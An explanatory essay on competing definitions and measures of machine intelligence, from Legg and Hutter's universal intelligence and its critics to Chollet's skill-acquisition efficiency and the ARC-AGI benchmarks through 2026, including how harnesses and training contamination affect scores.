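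Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever does anything else, all its rewards are 0 from then on, which they call going to hell. Suppose AIXI starts by giving this environment 100 times as much weight as the usual mixture. While AIXI obeys the policy, both make the same predictions, so nothing it sees can change the odds of 100 to 1. If it disobeys, it has one chance in 101 of avoiding hell, so disobeying is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore keep obeying as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, if the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of the digits right, while tossing a coin would get half right.

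Leike and Hutter can make AIXI score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible by keeping the original measure but building AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy. If they instead put the dogmatic prior into the measure, the chosen policy scores almost as high as any agent can, even if that policy is to do nothing. They can also leave AIXI unchanged, look up its first action, and design a measure that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

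An AIXI that matches the measure's reference machine still gets the top score, but almost any agent can score nearly as high if one chooses the right machine. Although Hutter helped invent the measure, he and Leike conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

They trace AIXI's bad behaviour to a lack of exploration, since an agent that never disobeys can't learn that the threat was empty. With extra exploration, one modified agent eventually performs well on average whichever machine its designer picks, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The extra exploration makes the agent less dogmatic, but it gives no basis for choosing which machine to use for scoring agents.

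### Do natural machines agree?

The usual defence is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Veness accepted that bad machines exist but believed that a simple, natural one would give sensible results. They saw some support for this in BF being the first and only machine they tried. The results also changed little when they switched the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or had the program print the observation before the reward.

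This is encouraging but quite weak evidence, and they say themselves that it is a single data point. All the variants were still BF. Most of the agents were also refinements of one another, so one would expect them to keep their order on many machines. The harder cases are agents with different strengths, like the generalist and the specialist, and there the evidence looks worse. Legg and Veness describe experiments by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others that used small environments with three, six or nine states and random connections between them. Humans did no better there than a basic Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suit algorithms better than people, which is plausible. But it means that a fairly simple way of choosing environments, which nobody had designed to be perverse, put people level with a program that almost everyone would consider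 less intelligent. (These environments didn't come from a reference machine in the full sense, so this doesn't directly refute the defence.)

The defence also needs an account of which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, because for any policy they can construct environments that reward it and punish its rivals. The ranking of any two agents that behave differently therefore depends on the weights, and it isn't enough to say that one is obviously better.

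According to Leike and Hutter, the physicist Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by looking at how easily machines can simulate each other. He imagined starting with any machine and repeatedly moving to another, with a move more likely when the translator between the two is shorter, to see which machines would be visited most in the long run. The process never settles into a stable pattern. One could instead allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. This requirement also wouldn't exclude every bad machine. In the 100-to-1 example, 7 extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction can be fairly short too if the policy is simple.

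I would therefore trust a ranking more if it held up on several quite different machines. — 

Legg and Veness likewise call for tests on further machines.

### Does simplicity deserve the weight?

People who agreed on a machine could still object to how strongly the measure favours simple environments. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, complains that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. The first claim is true because only finitely many programs are that short. Alexander doesn't derive the second, and Schaul and colleagues suggest the opposite about games, because complex games each have a tiny weight but are so numerous that together they count for a lot. In Legg and Veness's sample, nearly 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20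 or more.

The figure of 100 therefore depends on the machine, but a weaker version of Alexander's point holds for every machine. The weights have a finite total, so beyond some level of complexity all the remaining environments together count for almost nothing. Two agents that differ only in those environments will get nearly the same score, however impressive the difference is. This limits how well the measure scales to very capable systems.

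Alexander's alternative is to treat environments as voters. Each one votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and a mathematical object called an ultrafilter determines which groups of environments are large enough to win. This avoids relying on program lengths or favouring simple environments. However, the choice of ultrafilter affects the ranking, just as the choice of machine did. Mathematicians have also proved that nobody can write down a concrete example of the kind of ultrafilter needed to stop a single environment from deciding every vote. Alexander acknowledges that the method is no use for actual calculations.

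In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski doubt that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they find the word "simplicity" vague. They discuss one of machine learning researchers' arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, but it justifies simplicity as a means to learning well and doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Their own approach starts by ruling out any action that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They think there is no uniquely best way to choose among the rest. Under this approach, Leike and Hutter's theorem counts against a universal ranking because it means that the first step rules out no policy.

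Dominitz and Manski also criticize scientists who use Occam's razor to pick a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. This criticism doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits and gives them different weights.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises another doubt about Occam's razor, in the theory of prediction behind AIXI. The theory's predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, so enough data can correct a bad start. It is unclear what Occam's razor adds to this explanation. A predictor's exact starting weights matter less as data come in, but in universal intelligence the weights are part of the score, and more data will not correct them.

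### Limited knowledge and resources

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang (2019) instead defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited processing power, has to work in real time, and must be open to tasks that nobody prepared it for.

For example, a taxi driver in an unfamiliar city has a passenger who is late for a train. The driver doesn't have time to compare every possible route and may find a road closed. Taking the road that has been fastest all week is a sensible use of limited experience, even if an accident turns out to have blocked it. Wang would still call this adaptive, because adaptation refers to the attempt, not its result. Wang contrasts intelligence with fixed abilities, such as an animal's instinct or a program that always sorts lists in the same way.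 On this view, such a program isn't intelligent at all, even if it is extremely useful and never makes a mistake.

AIXI, by contrast, has unlimited computing power. Wang quotes Legg and Hutter as saying that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong", because we don't normally judge something's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang answers that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or not. People also don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility and picking the best, which is basically what AIXI does.

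Ordinary usage partly supports both counting and ignoring the resources an agent uses. We wouldn't call someone less intelligent for having a larger brain, but we do admire a quick answer. Universal intelligence ignores speed, because the agent can take as long as it needs for each action. If two chess programs always play the same moves, they get the same score, even if one needs a second per move and the other a century. Anyone who wants to run a test has to care about speed. Legg and Veness tested MC-AIXI on fewer programs than the other agents because it needed so much more computation, but its score doesn't reflect the extra computation.

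In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang objects to assuming unlimited resources and correcting that simplification later. Wang argues that scientists can often tackle problems one at a time, but not when the problems are aspects of a single one. Learning, planning and deciding what to ignore may all look quite different in a system that never has enough time.

Wang's definition is harder to turn into a score. An examiner can count successes, but can't judge whether a system made good use of its past experience without knowing what that experience was. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which is closer to how we use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. Wang's book already goes some way towards this by describing intelligence as an ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and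 resources. With that wording, Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about resources rather than goals.

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) builds on Wang's definition and objects to scoring software on its own. A program's success depends on its hardware and environment, including the people who decide what counts as success. For example, the same chess program will lose more games if its robot arm keeps knocking over the pieces. Bennett considers Legg and Hutter's measure, and Chollet's related one, subjective because they treat intelligence as a property of the software. Bennett instead describes body, environment and goals together as a task, and calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. Adaptability includes how much data and energy a system needs to adapt.

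This avoids weights but leaves many systems unranked. In the toy example, if completing a task means earning at least half the available reward, the generalist completes the first two tasks and the specialist only the third, so neither is more adaptable than the other. Bennett's standard for artificial general intelligence is an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments. This is easier to picture than a sum over all computable environments, but someone still has to decide which experiments are useful.

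Bennett also proposes an alternative to Occam's razor, which is to choose the rule that excludes the least while still meeting the requirements. If the known examples are 3, 5 and 7, "odd numbers" excludes less than "odd primes". Bennett reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, this method generalised successfully 110 to 500 per cent more often than choosing the simplest rule. Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, but the result is a reason not to assume that the shortest description always generalises best.

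### A measure without goals

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, drops goals and rewards altogether. Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's full description in bits:

I = log₂ N / C

N is the number of independent outputs, C is the length of the description, and I is the system's *intelligence density*. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly helps describe the other.

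For example, a table of all the products of two single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits, so its density is about 0.01. As the table is enlarged, its length grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of its outputs, so the density falls towards zero. The ordinary school method of multiplication needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. For numbers with n digits, log₂ N is about 6.6n, so the density is about 0.05 for six-digit numbers and 0.8 for hundred-digit ones, and it keeps growing. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit while its description stays the same length, and only memorizes if it has to store more for every new answer.

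Choi's definition of independence uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. But Choi argues that a short rule applied repeatedly to longer inputs must produce a growing number of independent outputs, and that an examiner can look for such a rule by testing inputs too large for the system to have stored. The choice of reference machine also matters much less here, because a fixed number of extra bits can change the density at any given size but can't stop it from growing.

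The measure works less well for comparing systems. Choi classes an addition program, a chess engine, a large language model and a human brain all as knowing their subjects, and within any single subject a small special-purpose program has a higher density than a brain. Choi regards the brain's low density as a consequence of its breadth. This is reasonable, but breadth is much of what people want a measure of intelligence to reflect.

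Because the measure leaves out goals, it also leaves out whether the answers are right. A system that produces endless wrong answers can have a growing density, and Choi acknowledges that a source of truly random output technically passes the test. Excluding such a source requires checking whether its outputs are correct for some subject, and someone has to specify what counts as correct. This is less than a full reward function, but it reintroduces a standard from outside the system. Choi sees the measure as complementary to Legg and Hutter's. Density describes how well a fixed mechanism covers one subject, while universal intelligence describes the ability to find or adapt a mechanism for each new environment.

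## Chollet: how efficiently a system learns new skills

Universal intelligence depends only on how an agent acts, not on how it came to act that way. A chess program given expert moves would get the same score as a player who worked them out alone, if the two behaved identically from then on. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this history is what matters. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gains relative to the built-in knowledge and experience it uses.

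### Why skill is not intelligence

When a person plays chess well, we can infer something about their intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, probably with abilities that are useful elsewhere too. This inference fails for machines, because developers can give a machine skill in two other ways.

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by building in knowledge, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by giving it more practice. Chollet's example of the second method is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on about 45,000 years of play. Within days of it being opened to the public, some players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. With enough examples, a system could do well at a fixed task just by looking up the most similar stored case. Chollet concludes that skill at a task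 doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks.

Developers can use extensive training to raise a model's score even on tests designed to prevent this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that runs Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, describes how a developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning it produced, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the model has seen so many similar cases that it needs little or no adaptation during the test. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions of the puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it.

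Chen worries that researchers who adopted Chollet's definition might neglect the highly accurate systems people need now. That is a reason to keep measuring skill too, but it doesn't show that skill and intelligence are the same.

### The terms of the formula

Chollet separates the learner, or *intelligent system*, from the *skill program* it writes to do the task. During training, the task presents situations, the skill program responds, and the learner uses the feedback to revise the program. After training, the program is evaluated without further help from the learner.

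The *scope* is the set of tasks the measure covers, and each task has a weight, ω, that reflects how much the tester values it. The *skill threshold*, θ, is the score a system must reach to count as having learned a task. A *curriculum*, C, is the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback in one training phase.

The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation, and K(S) its complexity in bits. K(S | X) is the number of bits needed to produce S given X. It is close to zero if X contains all of S, and close to K(S) if X is irrelevant.

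*Priors*, P, are the share of the solution that the system already has before training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | system at start)] / K(S)

*Experience*, E, is the relevant information the system receives during training. At each step, one works out how many of the bits it still lacks are supplied by the new data, and then adds up the steps:

E = Σ [K(S | system now) − K(S | system now, new data)] / K(S)

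A botany lecture adds nothing to a system's experience of chess. Repeating a chess demonstration adds to that experience only if the system hasn't already absorbed it, so slow learners accumulate more experience from the same material.

*Generalization difficulty*, GD, measures how far the evaluation goes beyond the training. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then:

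GD = K(S | T, system at start) / K(S)

Suppose a self-driving car trains only on dry roads. The shortest program that drives perfectly there will contain nothing about ice. If the evaluation takes place in winter, much of an adequate program is still missing, so GD is high. (Chollet's wording describes GD as the share of the solution that the training program explains, but the formula gives the share it leaves unexplained, which is what the argument needs.)

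The system's intelligence is then an average over all the tasks in the scope:

I = average of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The sum covers every curriculum that gets the system to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of each curriculum. In short, a task contributes skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed threshold.

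Bennett describes this definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's. Both average success over many tasks and rely on program lengths, but they treat simplicity differently. Legg and Hutter want to reward the simplest guess that fits the evidence. Chollet points out that a learner that always produces the simplest program consistent with its training will succeed only on tasks with zero generalization difficulty (GD), which add nothing to its score.

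Unless it is lucky, a better learner has to get the missing part of the solution from something in the training data that the shortest program ignores. For example, the car might have passed signs warning of ice, which made no difference on dry roads. The learner's starting knowledge can't be the source, because GD already takes that into account.

### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose the scope is a single task with a weight of 1, the skill threshold is 0.9, and the shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long. Three systems reach the threshold. The first learns from ten demonstrations and the second from ten million, while programmers wrote the whole solution into the third. Each learner has only one possible curriculum.

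| | Ten demonstrations | Ten million demonstrations | Solution built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 200 bits, so 0.2 | 200 bits, so 0.2 | 1,000 bits, so 1 |
| Experience | 10 × 80 bits, so 0.8 | 10,000,000 × 0.08 bits, so 800 | 0 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.45** | **0.000011** | **0** |

The first learner scores about 40,000 times as high as the second, for two reasons. The second learner started out lacking 800 bits of information and received 800,000, a thousand times what it needed, but failed to retain most of it. This accounts for a factor of 800. Its demonstrations also covered nearly every situation in the evaluation, so it had little need to generalize, which accounts for the remaining factor of 50.

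The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula. If the second learner had stored all ten million perfectly, no information would have counted twice, and its experience could not have been much more than 0.8. It would have scored about 0.009, only a fiftieth of the first learner's score, because its generalization difficulty would still be 0.01. The third system has the skill but scores zero for a similar reason, because it had nothing left to learn.

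The formula also leaves out how much computing a system does. The first learner would get the same score even if it needed a year and the output of a power station to learn from its ten demonstrations. Chollet mentions that efficiency could also be measured in time, energy, computation and risk, but he concentrates on information.

### Human tasks and core knowledge

Chollet limits the scope to tasks that humans can learn. Because of the "no free lunch" theorem, "general" intelligence has to mean general over some range of tasks. He argues that human intelligence is specialized too. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point.

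A fair comparison also requires test-takers to start with similar knowledge. Humans can't set aside what they were born with, so Chollet proposes giving machines the same starting point. He bases this on *core knowledge*, a theory developed by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others about what people know at birth or are primed to learn very early. It covers four areas: objects and how they move, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically have this knowledge before the age of four and that all humans share it.

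Language and culture are not part of core knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore excludes letters, digits, pictures of recognizable things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go".

Chen objects that using human intelligence as the reference makes the definition somewhat anthropocentric. Chollet answers that every intelligence test has a scope, whether or not its makers state it, and that a test of human-like intelligence should say that is what it tests. This answers the charge of hidden bias well, since even Legg and Hutter's measure depends on a choice of reference machine.

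Chollet's measure isn't universal, and he doesn't claim that it is. Its scope excludes tasks that no human could learn, so it can't measure how well a system would learn them. It is also unclear what starting knowledge would be fair for a group, which limits how well the definition extends to groups.

Chen also objects that Chollet's definition would seem to make intelligence decline with age, which few people believe, because children learn some things faster than adults. It would also seem to make AI systems far more intelligent than people, because they can memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. In this second objection, Chen confuses speed with efficiency, since Chollet divides by the information a system uses, not the time it takes. The first objection is harder to answer. One could reply that adults learn many things more easily because of what they already know, but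 that knowledge lowers their score in Chollet's formula.

Chen also argues that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula doesn't need a constant rate, because it uses a stated threshold, but the ranking of two learners can depend on which threshold the tester picks. Suppose one student reaches 90 per cent after 10 lessons and 95 per cent after 40, while another reaches 90 per cent after 20 lessons and 95 per cent after 25. The first student ranks higher if the threshold is 90 per cent, and the second ranks higher if it is 95.

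A more basic doubt is whether learning efficiency is what people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) considers it a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant told Gurevich that Chollet has a model, but that it is unclear which real-world phenomenon the model corresponds to.

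### Why nobody can calculate the score

Like universal intelligence, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate its exact value for a real system. Gurevich adds that no program can estimate Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed margin of error, however large.

The choice of programming language also matters more than Chollet suggests. He notes that switching languages changes a complexity by at most a constant, but Gurevich points out that this constant can be huge and that GD is a ratio. Suppose GD is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where every complexity is a million bits larger, GD becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

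With the same change, the formula would no longer distinguish the best learner in the made-up example from the system that learned nothing. GD would be close to 1 for all three systems. The learner with ten demonstrations and the system with the built-in solution would both score about 900, and the learner with ten million demonstrations would score about 1.1.

One can avoid this by choosing a language with little built-in information, as Gurevich accepts in principle, but somebody still has to choose the language. Gurevich notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formula, and thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it. On this reading, the formula summarizes what a good test should take into account.

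### What the benchmark leaves out

Chollet published such a test along with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The score is the share of tasks solved. In the first two versions, the terms of the formula fare as follows:

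| Term | In the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Skill | Measured, as right or wrong answers |
| Scope | A hand-made collection of grid puzzles |
| Task weights | None, since every puzzle counts equally |
| Curriculum | One fixed set of demonstrations per puzzle, with no averaging over others |
| Experience | Only a few demonstrations during the test, with no measure of earlier training |
| Priors | No measure, only an assumption that core knowledge is enough |
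| Generalization difficulty | No measure, although the designers try to make every puzzle new |

The benchmark therefore measures skill and is meant to hold everything else constant. Chollet thought measuring a system's priors was impractical, so he tried to make any priors beyond core knowledge useless. He also acknowledged in 2019 that the test didn't quantify generalization, and that nobody had yet established whether its scores predict anything outside the test.

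This approach works only if test-takers haven't prepared for the puzzles. The designers keep some puzzles secret, but a model can still be trained on similar ones. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning mentioned "Green (3)" although it hadn't been given the key matching numbers to colours. They infer that its training included a lot of ARC data, but they can't say how much this helped. Such training can only raise a model's benchmark score, but it would lower the score in the formula, where it counts as experience, or as priors if one treats the trained model as the starting point.

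*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and presents this as support for Chollet's framework. The finding does support looking beyond accuracy, but the survey compares cost with performance, and Chollet's formula does not include the cost of running a system.

The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with a human. *ARC-AGI-3* uses this one number to stand for data, time, computation and risk together. Counting actions partly restores the experience term, because a player learns about a game by acting in it. But reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions, so a system that computes for an hour before each move can get the same score as one that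 moves immediately. The count also doesn't measure how much training the system had beforehand.

The designers use program length to check that the games differ. They consider two games too similar if a single program can solve both and is no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, two games with 200-line solutions would fail the check if one 200-line program could solve both. This practical check is related to Chollet's complexity terms, but it compares games with each other, while his generalization difficulty compares a task with what the learner has already seen. Outsiders usually can't find out what a commercial model has already seen.

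Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, also objects that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap. This is a reasonable account of what a low score shows, but it doesn't explain much about what a high score shows. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether the success of OpenAI's o3 model on these puzzles shows that the model is intelligent or that the benchmark is a limited measure of intelligence. Answering this with Chollet's formula would require knowing the priors and experience that o3 brought to the test, which the benchmark doesn't record.

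## The ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 Chollet and his colleagues have released three versions of ARC-AGI, and the best AI systems now score above 95 per cent on all of them. Chollet's definition of intelligence has not changed, so the series shows what happens when researchers use a benchmark to measure what a definition describes.

### From coloured grids to reasoning models

In a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the first grid of each pair might contain several blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the second grid, every closed outline is filled with yellow. The test-taker must draw the second grid for a new arrangement of outlines. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and people take about 30 seconds on average.

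ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles combine several steps. For example, the colour inside each outline might depend on how many corners the outline has, with a key at the edge of the grid showing which colour goes with which number. People need about 300 seconds to solve one puzzle.

Programs made slow progress on the first version. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5 per cent in 2024, although developers had spent those years training larger models on more data.

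In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. However, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI later told the foundation that it had trained this model on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so some of the score may reflect practice.

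The public release of o3 scored 3 per cent on the second version in 2025. The designers had made the new puzzles harder to solve by brute-force search, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains. But the public o3 was also a different system from the one tested in December. OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on the puzzles, and it had less computation to use. The drop from 75.7 to 3 per cent therefore exaggerates how much harder the new puzzles were.

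Scores on the second version then rose too. The best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24 per cent, and in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to work out how to get through the maze, how fights work, how the patrols move and what the goal is. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

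The grid puzzles test whether someone can infer a rule from examples that the designers picked. In the games, players have to gather evidence and work out the goal themselves.

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by dividing the human baseline by the number of actions the AI used, then squaring that ratio. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 0.25 and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets a maximum of 1.15 per level so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Later levels count for more, and level five has five times the weight of level one.

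Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An AI completes the first two in 10 actions each and the next two in 20 each, but never completes the last. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 32 per cent. The AI completed four of the five levels, but someone who heard only the score might think it had failed most of the game.

### What 100 per cent means for people

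To set the baselines, the foundation paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and no instructions. The designers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

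The foundation originally based the baseline on the second-best player instead of the median. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, however well someone played afterwards. Changing the baseline and raising the maximum score per level together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

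The foundation often says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means only that at least two people solved each game. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two out of 14 solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

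The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. This is partly right, because the designers guaranteed the 100 per cent figure by discarding or revising any game that fewer than two people could solve. But selection can't explain most of the gap at launch, when the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Even OpenAI's estimate for an average person was nearly a hundred times higher.

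The same post also objects that the test hides superhuman performance. The score does hide it, since a player who needs half as many actions as the baseline gets hardly more credit than one who matches it.

### The model or the model with its memory

The foundation tests commercial models on 55 hidden games. Their scores rose from below 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months, but the scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and sends back its moves.

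| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8 per cent score scandalous for a model that could help refute mathematical conjectures. OpenAI was also puzzled and examined how its model had played. After every move, the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

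OpenAI then changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the benchmark. He still rejects software that was built to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. The foundation now publishes two scores, one from its standard setup, which lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, and one from a *provider adapter*, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

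ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends keeping the standard setup. The setup contains all the information needed to solve each game and is the same for every company, and the foundation believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence) should be able to manage with it.

For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems fairer. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter gives a model a similar memory without telling it anything about the games. The results also suggest that the standard setup largely tests note-taking, which is a much narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent with the standard setup and 98.0 per cent with the adapter.

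Changing the setup can even reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard setup but trails it by two points when each model uses its best setup. This is a practical version of the problem with universal intelligence, where the ranking of two agents could depend on the choice of reference machine.

Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this strategy, which people had supplied, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent for the same model weights on the standard setup.

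Strategies like this don't always transfer. In the foundation's own tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. The foundation also released a harness that solves all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. Like Ned Block's table of stored answers, it succeeds without any intelligence of its own.

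If an agent is whatever sits on one side of the exchange of signals, every one of these scores measures a real agent, made up of a model and its software. Under Chollet's definition, though, when people build knowledge of the games into the software, it counts among the system's priors and should lower its score, while a general-purpose memory contains no such knowledge. The line between software with and without that knowledge is close to the one Chollet drew, and it is more principled than a line between a model and everything outside it.

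The line is harder to apply when models build their own tools. In another harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for each game, including one to find routes through the maze and one to predict how the patrols moved. Because it wrote them during play, they could count as part of what it learned. But the human testers had no computer or even a notepad, and the foundation treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

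### What cost and action counts add

The foundation plots scores against cost, because it thinks intelligence involves solving problems with minimal resources. On the first version, o3 scored 87.5 per cent, but the last 12 points required a 172-fold increase in computation, which makes the score look less impressive.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so by that comparison the model was some 27 times as expensive as a person. The foundation notes that it was paying mostly for people's time and willingness to take part. It estimates that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. That figure isn't comparable with the price of a commercial model either, since customers pay for more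 than electricity.

AI was already cheaper than people on the grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that GPT-5.2 solved 52.9 per cent of the second version at $1.90 per task, while the foundation had paid people $5 per task plus an attendance fee.

More reasoning can also make a run cheaper. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent for about $49,800 with reasoning off, and 62.7 per cent for about $26,100 at its maximum reasoning setting. A likely reason is that a model wastes fewer moves when it understands the game.

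Unlike cost, action counts measure how much experience of a game a player needs. A program that makes random moves might be very cheap to run, but it will use far more actions than a person. With the adapter and at its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, its staff had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

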